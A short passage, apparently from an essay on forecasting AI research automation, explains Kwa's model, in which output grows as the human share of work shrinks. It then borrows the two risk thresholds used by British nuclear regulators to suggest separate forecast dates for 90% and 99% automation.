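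In Kwa's model, AI does its share of the work so quickly that the share left to people limits the pace. A fixed workforce therefore gets 10 times as much done when AI can do 90% of the work, 100 times as much at 99% and 1,000 times as much at 99.9%. Most of the practical effect could arrive before full automation, without a sudden jump at any particular percentage.

British nuclear regulators set two limits for a gradual risk. Koessler and colleagues report that the regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A forecaster could also use two thresholds for AI research, giving separate dates for 90% and 99% automation.
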